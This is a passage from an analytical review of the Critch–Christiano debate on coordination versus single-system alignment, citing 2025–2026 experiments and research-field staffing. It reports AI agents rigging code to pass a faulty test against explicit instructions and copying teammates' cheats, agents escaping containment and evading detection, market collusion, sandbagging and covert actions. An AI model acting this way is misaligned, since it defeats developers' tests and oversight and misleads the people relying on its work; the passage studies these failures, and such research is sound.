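Models can also start to behave badly without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to report any task they could not complete. Agents running the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted.

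The presence of other agents was only part of the reason for the cheating. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. Cheating also spread in networks where no code was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, and each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

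These agents disobeyed an explicit instruction, so they are not examples of systems that each serve their user. Christiano could reasonably say that a system that abandons its instructions when it sees others do so was never well aligned. Better models may avoid the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a cheat had been accepted in 84 cases, and it reported the faulty test every time. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

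The result is more damaging to the assumption that developers can measure alignment by testing one system at a time. A model that cheats 7% of the time might pass when tested alone and then cheat constantly in a team. Vaid's experiments cover only programming problems with one faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat, so they do not show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

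### Agents that drain a shared reserve

Agents can also follow their instructions and still do harm. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of the same model in charge of four electricity users who shared an energy reserve. Each agent could store energy, reduce its demand, add to the reserve or draw from it. Its only goal was to keep its own power on, and it could not communicate with the others. The reserve refilled itself, but more slowly once it fell below a certain level.

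The agents preserved the reserve as long as their total demand did not exceed the maximum it could replace in a round. When demand was 20% above that maximum, all three kinds of model took too much. Their requests early in the run averaged 1.21 times the maximum, and the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. All the agents later had less power as a result.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that perfectly rational users, even selfish ones, would have sustained the reserve if they valued power in the next round 95% as much as power now. The agents therefore harmed themselves, as well as each other, by thinking too little about the future. They resemble the loyal but incompetent military advisers. More far-sighted agents might have avoided the failure without any agreement.

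Earlier research supports this. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that few models sustained the shared resource in GovSim, a 2024 simulation of fisheries, pastures and pollution, mostly because they failed to reason about long-term consequences. But better reasoning does not always help. The same paper describes an experiment in which agents could pay to punish others who did not contribute to a common fund. Models designed for reasoning more often refused to pay and contributed less themselves, which left both them and the group worse off.

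Letting agents make their own rules can help a group survive. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a fishery and voted on rules that the simulation then enforced. When fish were plentiful, making rules this way raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. It gave no advantage when the fishery could not feed all five, which is when a group would most need good rules.

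### Assistants that do what their users ask

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of Critch's argument about imitation. The researchers asked three commercial models to write strategies for simple games, to benefit either the player or the group, and then to turn the strategies into programs. This produced 9,216 programs, which could play one another in groups of up to 256.

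In one game, each player has 1 unit and can keep it or contribute it to a common fund. The fund doubles and all players share it equally, so everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Each player gets back half of their own contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64, so the temptation to keep their unit is much stronger in the larger group.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy others whose assistants had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish assistants displaced public-spirited ones, and everyone did poorly. The assistants were broadly doing what their users had asked, so making them more obedient would not have solved the problem.

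The experiment leaves out most of what Christiano was relying on. The assistants could not communicate or make agreements, no government could step in, and Willis and colleagues chose games in which selfishness harms the group. They describe where imitation tends to lead but do not predict how quickly real users would get there. An assistant that really served its user might point out that everyone would gain from a binding agreement.

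Sometimes the harm falls on people outside the group. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which language models in simulated markets colluded or divided the market without explicit instructions. Collusion typically benefits sellers at their customers' expense. Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which AI companies' programs competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and overloaded some of them until they went offline. Serving the companies more faithfully would not have protected the websites.

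These are the clearest cases of systems that serve their users but together cause harm. The harm falls far short of extinction, and people could address it through ordinary competition law or technical limits on downloads. Critch's argument requires similar harms to become much larger and to keep growing after people have noticed them.

### Do companies still check?

In Critch's story, competition makes companies give up human checks they would rather keep. To test this prediction, researchers would need several years of figures from several rival companies on how many of their AI systems' decisions people still approve, along with the reasons for dropping each check. A single figure from one company would be weak evidence, because the company might be keeping people only where AI could not yet do the work alone.

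Companies may also replace human checks with cheaper ones. Willis and colleagues expect AI assistants to make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one. They propose that developers instead read and test an assistant's whole strategy before deployment, as was possible with the programs in the experiment. This would be much harder for an AI chief executive that ran on a large neural network.

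Another option is to have AI check AI. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each agent's code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But other agents could still see the rejected code, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat then also cheated. Honest agents could help by warning their teammates, but mainly if they did so early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

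## Alignment or coordination: where an additional researcher helps most

Critch and Christiano both wanted progress on alignment and coordination, but they disagreed about what an additional researcher should work on. Critch wanted that person to study how AI-enabled companies and countries could bargain with and govern one another. Christiano thought aligning one system with one user was the easiest way to make progress.

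Critch opposed moving existing alignment researchers to multi/multi delegation unless they were naturally interested in it, and he told Christiano that technology companies still needed people like him. He recommended it to newcomers, especially those who would otherwise make AI more capable. But he thought that a second Christiano, with the same concerns and no chosen field, would do more good by studying multi/multi delegation.

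### Safer AI, or the same AI sooner?

Critch scored alignment research low partly because he expected it to bring AI into use sooner without making it much safer. Christiano asked whether he was assuming that a company releases a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level. If so, better research brings the release forward but leaves the system just as reliable when it is released. Critch said this was more or less his view, since he thought reliability mattered so much in these decisions that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities, for example by releasing a system when its reliability and speed add up to some threshold.

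An example with invented numbers shows how much the release rule matters. Suppose a system scores 40 for reliability and 40 for speed, and each score rises by 2 points a month. Under Critch's rule, the company releases the system when reliability reaches 60. Under Christiano's rule, the company releases it when the two scores add up to 120. Either way, the release comes in month 10. Now suppose an advance in alignment research adds 8 points to reliability at the start.

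| | Release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, no advance | Month 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Critch's rule, with the advance | Month 6 | 60 | 52 |
| Christiano's rule, with the advance | Month 8 | 64 | 56 |

Under Critch's rule, the whole advance goes into an earlier release. Under Christiano's, the system comes out two months earlier and is also 4 points more reliable. How much of the advance survives under his rule depends on how fast the two scores are growing:

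share kept as reliability = growth of speed / (growth of speed + growth of reliability)

If speed rises by 3 points a month and reliability by 1, three quarters of the advance remains in the released system. So if Christiano is right, alignment research improves safety most when capability is improving much faster than reliability.

The two rules also give different results when capability advances. If the 8 points go to speed instead, Critch's company still waits until month 10, when reliability reaches 60, while Christiano's releases the system in month 8 at 56. Christiano pointed out that companies in Critch's own story follow the second pattern, adopting less reliably aligned systems in exchange for more capability. Critch answered that companies do have a threshold, but a low one. In his view, they wait until a system is reliable enough to serve their own competitive interests, which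 may be far less reliable than human survival requires.

Real release decisions contain some of both. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it. This decision followed Christiano's rule, with popularity in place of speed. OpenAI then promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release, which would bring it closer to Critch's rule.

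A decision from 2026 looks more like a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Some staff were already using it and saw failures that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before it restored limited access. An employee quoted in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* thought it boded well that the company had taken down a well-loved system "at expense to internal acceleration". The alignment work probably had both of the effects in dispute, letting staff return to the model sooner and making it safer than the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

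Companies can act only on the reliability they measure. Suppose the system in the same example really starts at 32 for reliability, but the company's tests put it at 40. Under Critch's rule, the company releases it in month 10 with a true score of 52. Better tests would delay the release until month 14 and raise the true score to 60. Research that exposes hidden faults can therefore delay a system's release and make the released system safer, even if Critch is right about how companies decide when to release. This fits his high score for interpretability, but it counts against his broader claim that alignment research mostly hastens deployment.

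In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but restricted Mythos 5. This complicates both rules because the company set different standards for different users. These cases are too few to settle the question, and companies choose which ones to publish. Critch and Christiano gave up trying to agree about release dates, partly because so much of the relevant information is confidential.

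Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, thinks partial success at alignment may be the most dangerous stage, which he calls the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is not worth deploying, but a somewhat better one is useful enough that companies have a huge incentive to deploy it before anyone has good reason to trust it. He imagines a developer who can earn a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. That is 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, or one for every $125,000 earned, but the developer's own risk of dying is only one in a million.

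If Krueger is right, the value of improving a system's alignment depends on whether the system has already been released. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, so better alignment can no longer do much to trigger their release. But it could still lead a board to put AI in charge of a company.

Another commenter on Critch's post, Nisan, expected companies to deploy systems with "slipshod alignment" in any case. Nisan then used Critch's own argument about governance demands against him, arguing that better alignment methods would let governments more credibly demand that companies stop selling products that do things literally nobody wants.

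RLHF is the closest thing to a historical test because it is an alignment method that developers used to make chatbots people wanted to use. Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), though he denied that all RLHF research is automatically beneficial. In the comments, he considered the suggestion that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that such an increase could bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, forward by one or two weeks. That would be a small harm compared with the benefit of a useful safety method. But the estimate covers only investment, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had sped up AI in other ways too.

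### Will companies solve alignment anyway?

Critch expected companies to work hard on alignment for their own reasons. In 2020 he argued that a company needs its products to work in changing conditions, and that advertisers have always needed to know what customers want. He predicted that preference learning would not be neglected at all by 2030. In 2021 he said he would start sending newcomers to alignment if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want, but he did not expect this to happen.

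Christiano replied that in Critch's own story these companies try to solve alignment and fail. He took Critch to mean that they would try so hard that extra researchers would hardly change the result. Critch said this was not his position. He favoured coordination because relations between many parties will greatly affect what companies want their systems to do. Those relations would still affect a company that had solved alignment completely.

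Someone can accept Critch's view of incentives and still reject his priorities. Rohin Shah estimated a 10% risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment if nobody worked on it out of concern for the long-term future. He said the risk was not higher mainly because existing incentives were strong. But he was much more optimistic than Critch that society would govern AI adequately by default.

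Incentives may also depend on how visible the danger is. In another debate, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risk appeared. His opponent expected 1% to 5%, and thought the bigger problem was turning money and time into effective research, because alignment is so difficult.

By late 2026 companies were clearly trying to align their AI systems but had not succeeded. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as cyberattacks. Those who favour alignment research and those who favour coordination research could both cite these incidents as evidence, since the agents were misaligned and some of the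 danger came from their working together.

The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff is a clearer test of commercial incentives. OpenAI was using the model as well as developing it, so it had strong reasons to want it to behave well, yet its tests missed failures that staff later saw. This supports Christiano's point that companies can try to align a model and fail. But OpenAI also noticed the failures and improved the model before restoring access, as Critch would expect of a company with its own reasons to fix them.

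Extra research can help with such problems. In 2025 Apollo Research, an outside safety group, worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though the models still misbehaved seriously in a few cases. The result also shows that people outside a company can contribute, at least if the company gives them access.

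None of this directly measures what one more researcher would add. Suppose progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, and 1,000 people work on alignment and 50 on coordination. One more person then adds about 20 times as much progress to coordination as to alignment. Alignment would be the better choice only if each unit of progress there were worth over 20 times as much. Evidence of serious failures makes progress on alignment more valuable, but it could also mean the problem is too hard for one person to achieve much.

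Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tentatively estimated how the risk of an AI takeover depends on political will. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The current bottleneck is political will* reports his figures. He puts the risk at about 45% if safety efforts stay near today's level, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. The difference seems to favour work on coordination, but the post attributes part of it to the time that a slowdown would give companies to apply technical safety work, so an agreement would reduce the risk less if researchers had nothing ready to apply.

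### Can coordination research wait for AI?

Kosoy had cautiously suggested that aligned systems could design more cooperative successors. Shulman was more confident, and doubted that technical work on multi-agent reinforcement learning was particularly helpful, because aligned systems could do it once they were smart enough. If they are right, a researcher who solves a coordination problem today only saves future AI some work, and helping to solve alignment matters more because that future work depends on it.

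Nisan gave an example of how coordination could depend on alignment. Once developers can build an agent that does what one person wants, they could build one that helps two people write a contract within limits set by a third. Sloppy alignment might not be good enough for this.

Critch called leaving questions of social choice to future AI "a terrible idea" because people would be unable to check the answers. He accepted that an extremely well-aligned system might redesign itself to be fairer and easier for society to understand if it inferred that its users needed this. But he preferred to make systems fair and understandable from the start rather than rely on them to fix themselves later.

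AI's record in mathematics supports part of Kosoy and Shulman's case. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Also that year, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Many open problems in coordination research are also mathematical, such as how well a voting rule can resist manipulation, so AI systems can probably make progress on them.

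But people could check those results. Human graders marked the Olympiad proofs, and AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score each attempt. Suppose an AI system proposes a rule for dividing computing power between countries. Proof-checking software could confirm that no country gains by misreporting its needs, but it could not determine whether preventing false reports should matter more than protecting poor countries. People who had never studied such trade-offs might not notice that the system had made that choice for them.

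An AI system might also do poor work on purpose. The 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for sabotage and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Deliberately weak work would be much harder to recognise in a proposal for governing relations between countries than in mathematics, because such a proposal has no answer key.

The commenter William_S suggested a middle position. Aligned AI might eventually solve many of the other problems, but people should still work on them so that they have tolerable solutions before then and can check the AI's answers. That justifies keeping human experts on coordination, even if they don't solve every problem themselves.

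The second half of Shulman's argument weighs against waiting. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between people, while they were still developing AI. These problems had clearly arrived by 2026. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. If companies need a slowdown to build a trustworthy system, they cannot wait for that system to set the terms of the slowdown.

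Christiano doubted that computer scientists were best placed to improve institutions. He thought that work on the coordination problems people already have was generally more valuable than multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thought Christiano was underestimating technical work, and gave the example of blockchain, which lets people make agreements enforced by computer code. He said that this technical idea had changed how people cooperate and that more such ideas were worth looking for, though he did not claim that blockchain would save the world.

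### What Critch and Krueger did next

Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, warned researchers against looking for a technical field that would help humanity however people applied it. He wrote that no such field exists, alignment included. The same reasoning applies to coordination research, since methods that help rivals agree to a slowdown could also help them collude.

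By then he was running a company that uses AI in healthcare, for reasons he explained in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). In addition to his 50% estimate for a gradual loss of the economy to machines, he saw a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. In 2021 he had put the chance of a single AI-enabled power taking over the world at about 3% at most. The two figures describe different events, but by 2024 he clearly considered the control problem very large. He spent most of his time on something else because many other people were already working on control, and he thought he was good at anticipating problems more than five years away. He still spent one to one and a half days a week on control.

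Critch had also come to think that some people would accept human extinction, with machines as the species that replaces humanity. He calls this attitude "successionism". From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, held this view. His sample was informal, but the argument holds even if the number is small. An obedient AI system would serve these people as well as anyone else, so better alignment would not stop them from building an economy without humans.

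Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. If these industries grow rich from AI, they will have the means and the motive to lobby for policies that keep people alive. Critch calls this regulatory capture by humanity, using the idea more favourably than Filan does. He chose healthcare partly because a country is less likely to feel threatened by a rival's better hospitals than by its better weapons. Healthcare also makes the problem of alignment concrete, because it involves deciding how to care for patients while respecting their consent.

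In the comments on the healthtech post, he said that patients could hire his company to collect their medical records, research a question and help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. This is useful, but unlikely to change the direction of the world economy. The plan is also weak by Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because healthcare companies need patients who can pay, directly or through insurers and governments, and the companies' political influence would shrink if people lost their incomes to automation.

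In his 2023 talk, Krueger asked technical researchers to do much more to support governance. He argued that alignment would not be enough, because giving everyone a vastly more capable assistant might produce something like anarchy, while giving one to a single developer would concentrate power. On 7 November 2025 he announced his non-profit, Evitable, in *AI is not inevitable*. He wrote that the barriers to stopping the race were "political, not technical", and that Evitable would inform and organise the public. He proposed that governments agree to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which he thought feasible because few suppliers are involved.

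On the podcast For Humanity in 2026, Krueger said society had less than five years to change course. When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Krueger welcomed it but told Vennavally-Rao that the plan did not go far or fast enough. He wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on developing more powerful AI. Enforcing one would still require some technical research, since governments would have to verify that nobody was secretly making or using AI chips.

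## How far mainstream alignment work took up the framing

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Critch predicted that people concerned with existential risk would go on neglecting multi/multi delegation for at least three to five years. A major reason was that Christiano doubted most of the technical work on coordination that Critch recommended.

The prediction was right about staffing. At the end of 2025, only a few dozen people worked full-time on the safety of many AI systems or many principals, while more than 500 worked on improving the behaviour of individual models. But the ideas spread more widely. Researchers argued about Critch's stories for years, and by 2026 an international report listed the stability of groups of agents among its basic principles.

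### How researchers first classified the risk

In August 2020, three months after CHAI announced ARCHES, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations. They received 75 replies and published the main results as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause:

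- a single hostile superintelligence that takes over the world
- many AI systems that seek influence and then fail together, from Christiano's 2019 post
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, from the same post
- a war between humans that AI makes possible or worse
- deliberate misuse of AI

The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" got the highest median, 20%.

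None of the five scenarios that Carlier and his colleagues chose was a disaster caused by many systems that each served their users. Christiano's two stories involve many systems, but those systems pursue the wrong goals. Critch published the Production Web seven months later, so it could not have been included. ARCHES had already described uncoordinated development and the economic displacement of humans. But Carlier and his colleagues chose the scenarios that had featured most in earlier discussions, and few people had had time to discuss ARCHES. The omission therefore reflects what the field was talking about in mid-2020, not a judgment of Critch and Krueger's argument.

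The field was at least open to new ideas. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or higher, and the median respondent's confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had become less worried about a single superintelligence since they entered the field. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. But the median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control.

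Two years later, the AGI safety team at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, reviewed ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) explains the method, and the companion post *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) gives each account's strengths and weaknesses. The team sorted the accounts by what goes wrong technically and by how this leads to catastrophe. In specification gaming, training rewards behaviour that a competent and well-motivated AI would not choose. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The table shows how many accounts fell into each category.

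| Technical cause | A misaligned system seeks power | Many systems interact in ways people cannot easily stop |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 1 | 2 |
| Both causes | 5 | 0 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 2 | 0 |

The Production Web is one of the two accounts in the top right. The other is Christiano's story about easily measured goals.

This placement presupposes Christiano's position in his dispute with Critch. Both technical causes are faults in how developers train a system, so the table has no row for systems that serve their users well and still cause a disaster together. The team had limited its review to misaligned AI and to risks whose main source is technical, which excludes such disasters by definition. It acknowledged that scenarios with many systems could have other technical causes and that it had not analysed them much. The figure of two in ten therefore reflects how alignment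 researchers sorted the literature and is little evidence of how likely they thought each kind of disaster was.

The review calls the Production Web plausible, because society already has similar problems with fossil fuel companies, and credits it with giving specific scenarios. The one weakness it lists is that commenters thought such failures would no longer threaten humanity's existence if "single-single alignment is solved". The review's team had adopted Critch and Krueger's vocabulary, but used it to record the objection that one-to-one alignment might be enough.

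DeepMind's researchers also accepted that any realistic scenario would include many AI systems, but they did not think this was the main source of danger. The catastrophe they considered most likely starts with a system trained by RLHF that comes to seek power and hides its aims from its developers. They expected that important people would not understand the warning signs, and thought it might be unclear who really controlled AI development. In their account, much as in Shulman's, poor coordination is a reason nobody stops a misaligned system.

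In a later comment under the post, someone who used the classification in introductory talks suggested one main addition, an explanation of why it might be hard to keep a capable system from deceiving people. This addition also concerns a single system.

### Links and reading lists

Critch's posts had many readers. LessWrong, the forum connected to the Alignment Forum, included Critch's post scoring ten research fields in its "Best of LessWrong 2020". More than 100 later posts and comments link to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, counting cross-posts separately, with the latest from June 2026. They include a 2024 reading list for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, and a 2024 post on the need for experiments with several agents. Adam Shimi required everyone he mentored in alignment to study Critch's stories.

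A link is weak evidence of agreement. Some of these links come from Critch himself, some from lists of prizes and votes, and some from critics. Both of DeepMind's 2022 posts include such links, but they gave his scenario a low priority. The links show that alignment researchers who passed over multi/multi delegation usually had the chance to consider it.

### The cooperative AI programme

In 2021 Critch worried more about who was researching groups of agents than about a shortage of such research. Multi-agent reinforcement learning was popular and growing, but there was almost no overlap between the researchers who thought technically about existential risk and those who thought technically about group behaviour.

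Critch named one important exception, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Its lead author, Allan Dafoe, ran a centre for AI governance at Oxford at the time. His co-authors were DeepMind researchers with strong backgrounds in multi-agent learning, including Joel Leibo, who was not on DeepMind's safety team. Critch hoped for more such crossovers.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" came out about half a year after ARCHES, so ARCHES may have influenced it. But the paper came from its own research tradition, and Critch welcomed it as a promising meeting of two fields without claiming that it grew out of his work. It is safer to treat cooperative AI as a neighbouring programme that reached many of the same problems from game theory and machine learning.

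That programme soon had its own institution, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems and between AI and people. In 2025 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and a large group of co-authors, divided failures into miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, in which their goals differ; and collusion, in which they cooperate when people do not want them to. These categories depend on the agents' incentives, whereas Critch and Krueger's depend on the number of people and systems. If two rival shipping companies' agents book the same dock by mistake, they have miscoordinated, and if they agree to keep a third company out, they have colluded, but both cases are multi/multi in ARCHES.

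In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of more limited agents with complementary skills, and that safety work on single systems could miss it. They propose controlled markets for agents, with rules for transactions, audits and reputations. Their concern resembles the ARCHES example in which one group's system becomes prepotent by using another group's algorithm. But they mainly ask where dangerous capability will emerge, while Critch and Krueger also ask how rival human principals will share control.

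The crossovers that Critch wanted happened on a small scale. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names Dafoe among Google DeepMind's safety researchers and lists papers by Leibo under three areas of multi-agent work. It also names Critch and Vincent Conitzer under three areas each. Critch had recommended Conitzer's research group in 2020 for its work on the foundations of agency.

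### Staff and money at the end of 2025

In 2025, the consultancy Arb Research gave this work a new top-level category called "Multi-agent first". It has six areas, with staff counted in full-time equivalents.

| Area | Aim | Staff | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fit AI into the best existing human practices and institutions | 5 | ARIA, OpenAI, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
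| Aligning to the social contract | Base AI's values on civic principles that people with different aims could accept | 5–10 | DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Predict how AI systems will behave towards one another | 10 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Cooperative AI Foundation, DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Design, test and audit groups of AI systems | 10–15 | Coefficient Giving, DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation |
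| Aligned to who? | Take account of many people's values and cultures | 5–15 | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund, DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Aligning what? | Align institutions, markets and cultures as well as single systems | 5–10 | Future of Life Institute, Emmett Shear |

The total is 40 to 65 people, though some may be counted twice because several names recur. Only the two areas about multiple AIs, with 20 to 25 people, deal directly with how AI systems affect each other. Most of the other work is closer to the multi/single problem of whose values a system should follow.

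By comparison, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means improving a model by adjusting its outputs through training and instructions. That is about 8 to 12 times the multi-agent total. More than 100 people test what models can do. Between 30 and 60 test models for scheming, in which a system pretends to be aligned while it pursues another goal, and that is about as many as work in all six multi-agent areas combined.

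These figures are rough. Arb Research's staff are not specialists in most of the areas, spent about two hours on each and used only public information. They left out most policy work, which employs many people who care about coordination. They also did not count university researchers who study auctions, voting or multi-agent learning without any interest in existential risk. The estimates support a claim about the AI safety community, which was also the subject of Critch's prediction, but not about computer science as a whole. They predate any hiring in 2026.

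The list of funders shows which organizations are interested, but not how much they give. DeepMind funds four of the six areas, and the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, fund three each. OpenAI funds one, and Anthropic is not listed. By contrast, most of the AI industry funds iterative alignment.

Several theoretical areas that concern a single system are even smaller. Vanessa Kosoy's programme, which seeks a mathematical theory of what it means for an agent to be aligned with a person, has three people. Between one and ten people work on agents that can modify themselves without losing their goals. Multi/multi delegation is therefore one of several neglected areas. The well-staffed areas are mostly those whose results a company can apply to its current models.

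### Critch's forecasts for 2030

In his November 2020 post, Critch scored how neglected each field was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. A score of ten means very neglected, by which he meant that the field had too little technical progress.

| Field | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
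| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

He expected every field to become less neglected, with the average neglect score falling from 4.6 in 2020 to 2.8 in 2030. The three fields with several human principals would still average 3.7 in 2030, compared with 2.3 for the four fields with one principal. This fits his prediction about multi/multi delegation.

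Critch's forecast for agent foundations looks the most accurate so far, with about three years to go. He thought about half of the world's progress in the field came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and did not expect universities to take up the work. Kosoy's programme and related programmes have very few staff, which suggests he was right.

He was right about investment in preference learning but probably wrong about progress. As he predicted, companies employ hundreds of people to make models do what users want. But a score of 0 would mean that the field had already made all the progress the world needs, and OpenAI still released a model that flattered its users in 2025. In 2026, agents still cheated on tasks after being explicitly told not to.

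Critch predicted the steepest falls, of four points each, for interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning. He expected companies to invest in interpretability because developers who understand their systems can improve them faster. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability teams, but progress has been uneven. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported poor results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, a popular method of splitting a network's activity into parts that people can interpret, and made the method a lower priority.

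He expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to grow because agents that train against each other give each other harder and harder problems to learn from. That is a reason to expect progress in capability, but not in getting groups of agents to behave well. In 2026, agents drained a shared energy reserve or copied their teammates' cheating, which suggests that progress on group behavior is far behind what the world needs. His forecast of zero by 2030 therefore looks much too optimistic.

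Critch gave accountability the highest forecast of any field except agent foundations. In this field, the law has moved faster than the technical work. In 2020 he complained that no public rules covered how a company handled dangerous AI inside its own laboratory. By the end of 2025, California's Senate Bill 53, a law on advanced AI, applied to all five American developers that Arb Research profiles, and four of them also had obligations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Lawmakers acted before accountability research had matured, much as Holtman had argued they could.

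Computational social choice has new work on RLHF and voting, but only 5 to 15 people work in the closest area on Arb Research's list. Critch's forecast of 4 seems reasonable, or perhaps slightly low.

### What the laboratories changed

AI companies had to deal with models that serve several parties, because a chatbot usually has at least three: the company that trained it, the business that builds a product with it and the person who uses the product. The companies handled this mostly by ranking the parties. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly gets the most trust, followed usually by the businesses it calls operators and then by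 users. This order is not strict, however, and users are protected from some operator instructions.

If a travel agency tells its assistant to recommend only its own hotels, and a customer asks for the cheapest room in town, a ranking of the two parties determines whose instruction takes priority. It does not combine their preferences, as a voting rule or Critch's negotiable agent would. It also does not settle which of two equally ranked customers gets the last room.

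Anthropic's constitution goes a little further, with guidance on how Claude should treat people and AI agents who are not its principals. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This is a rule for one agent in a multi/multi setting. If every company's agent followed it, there would be less deception in negotiations, but the agents could still agree on a deal that harms a third party.

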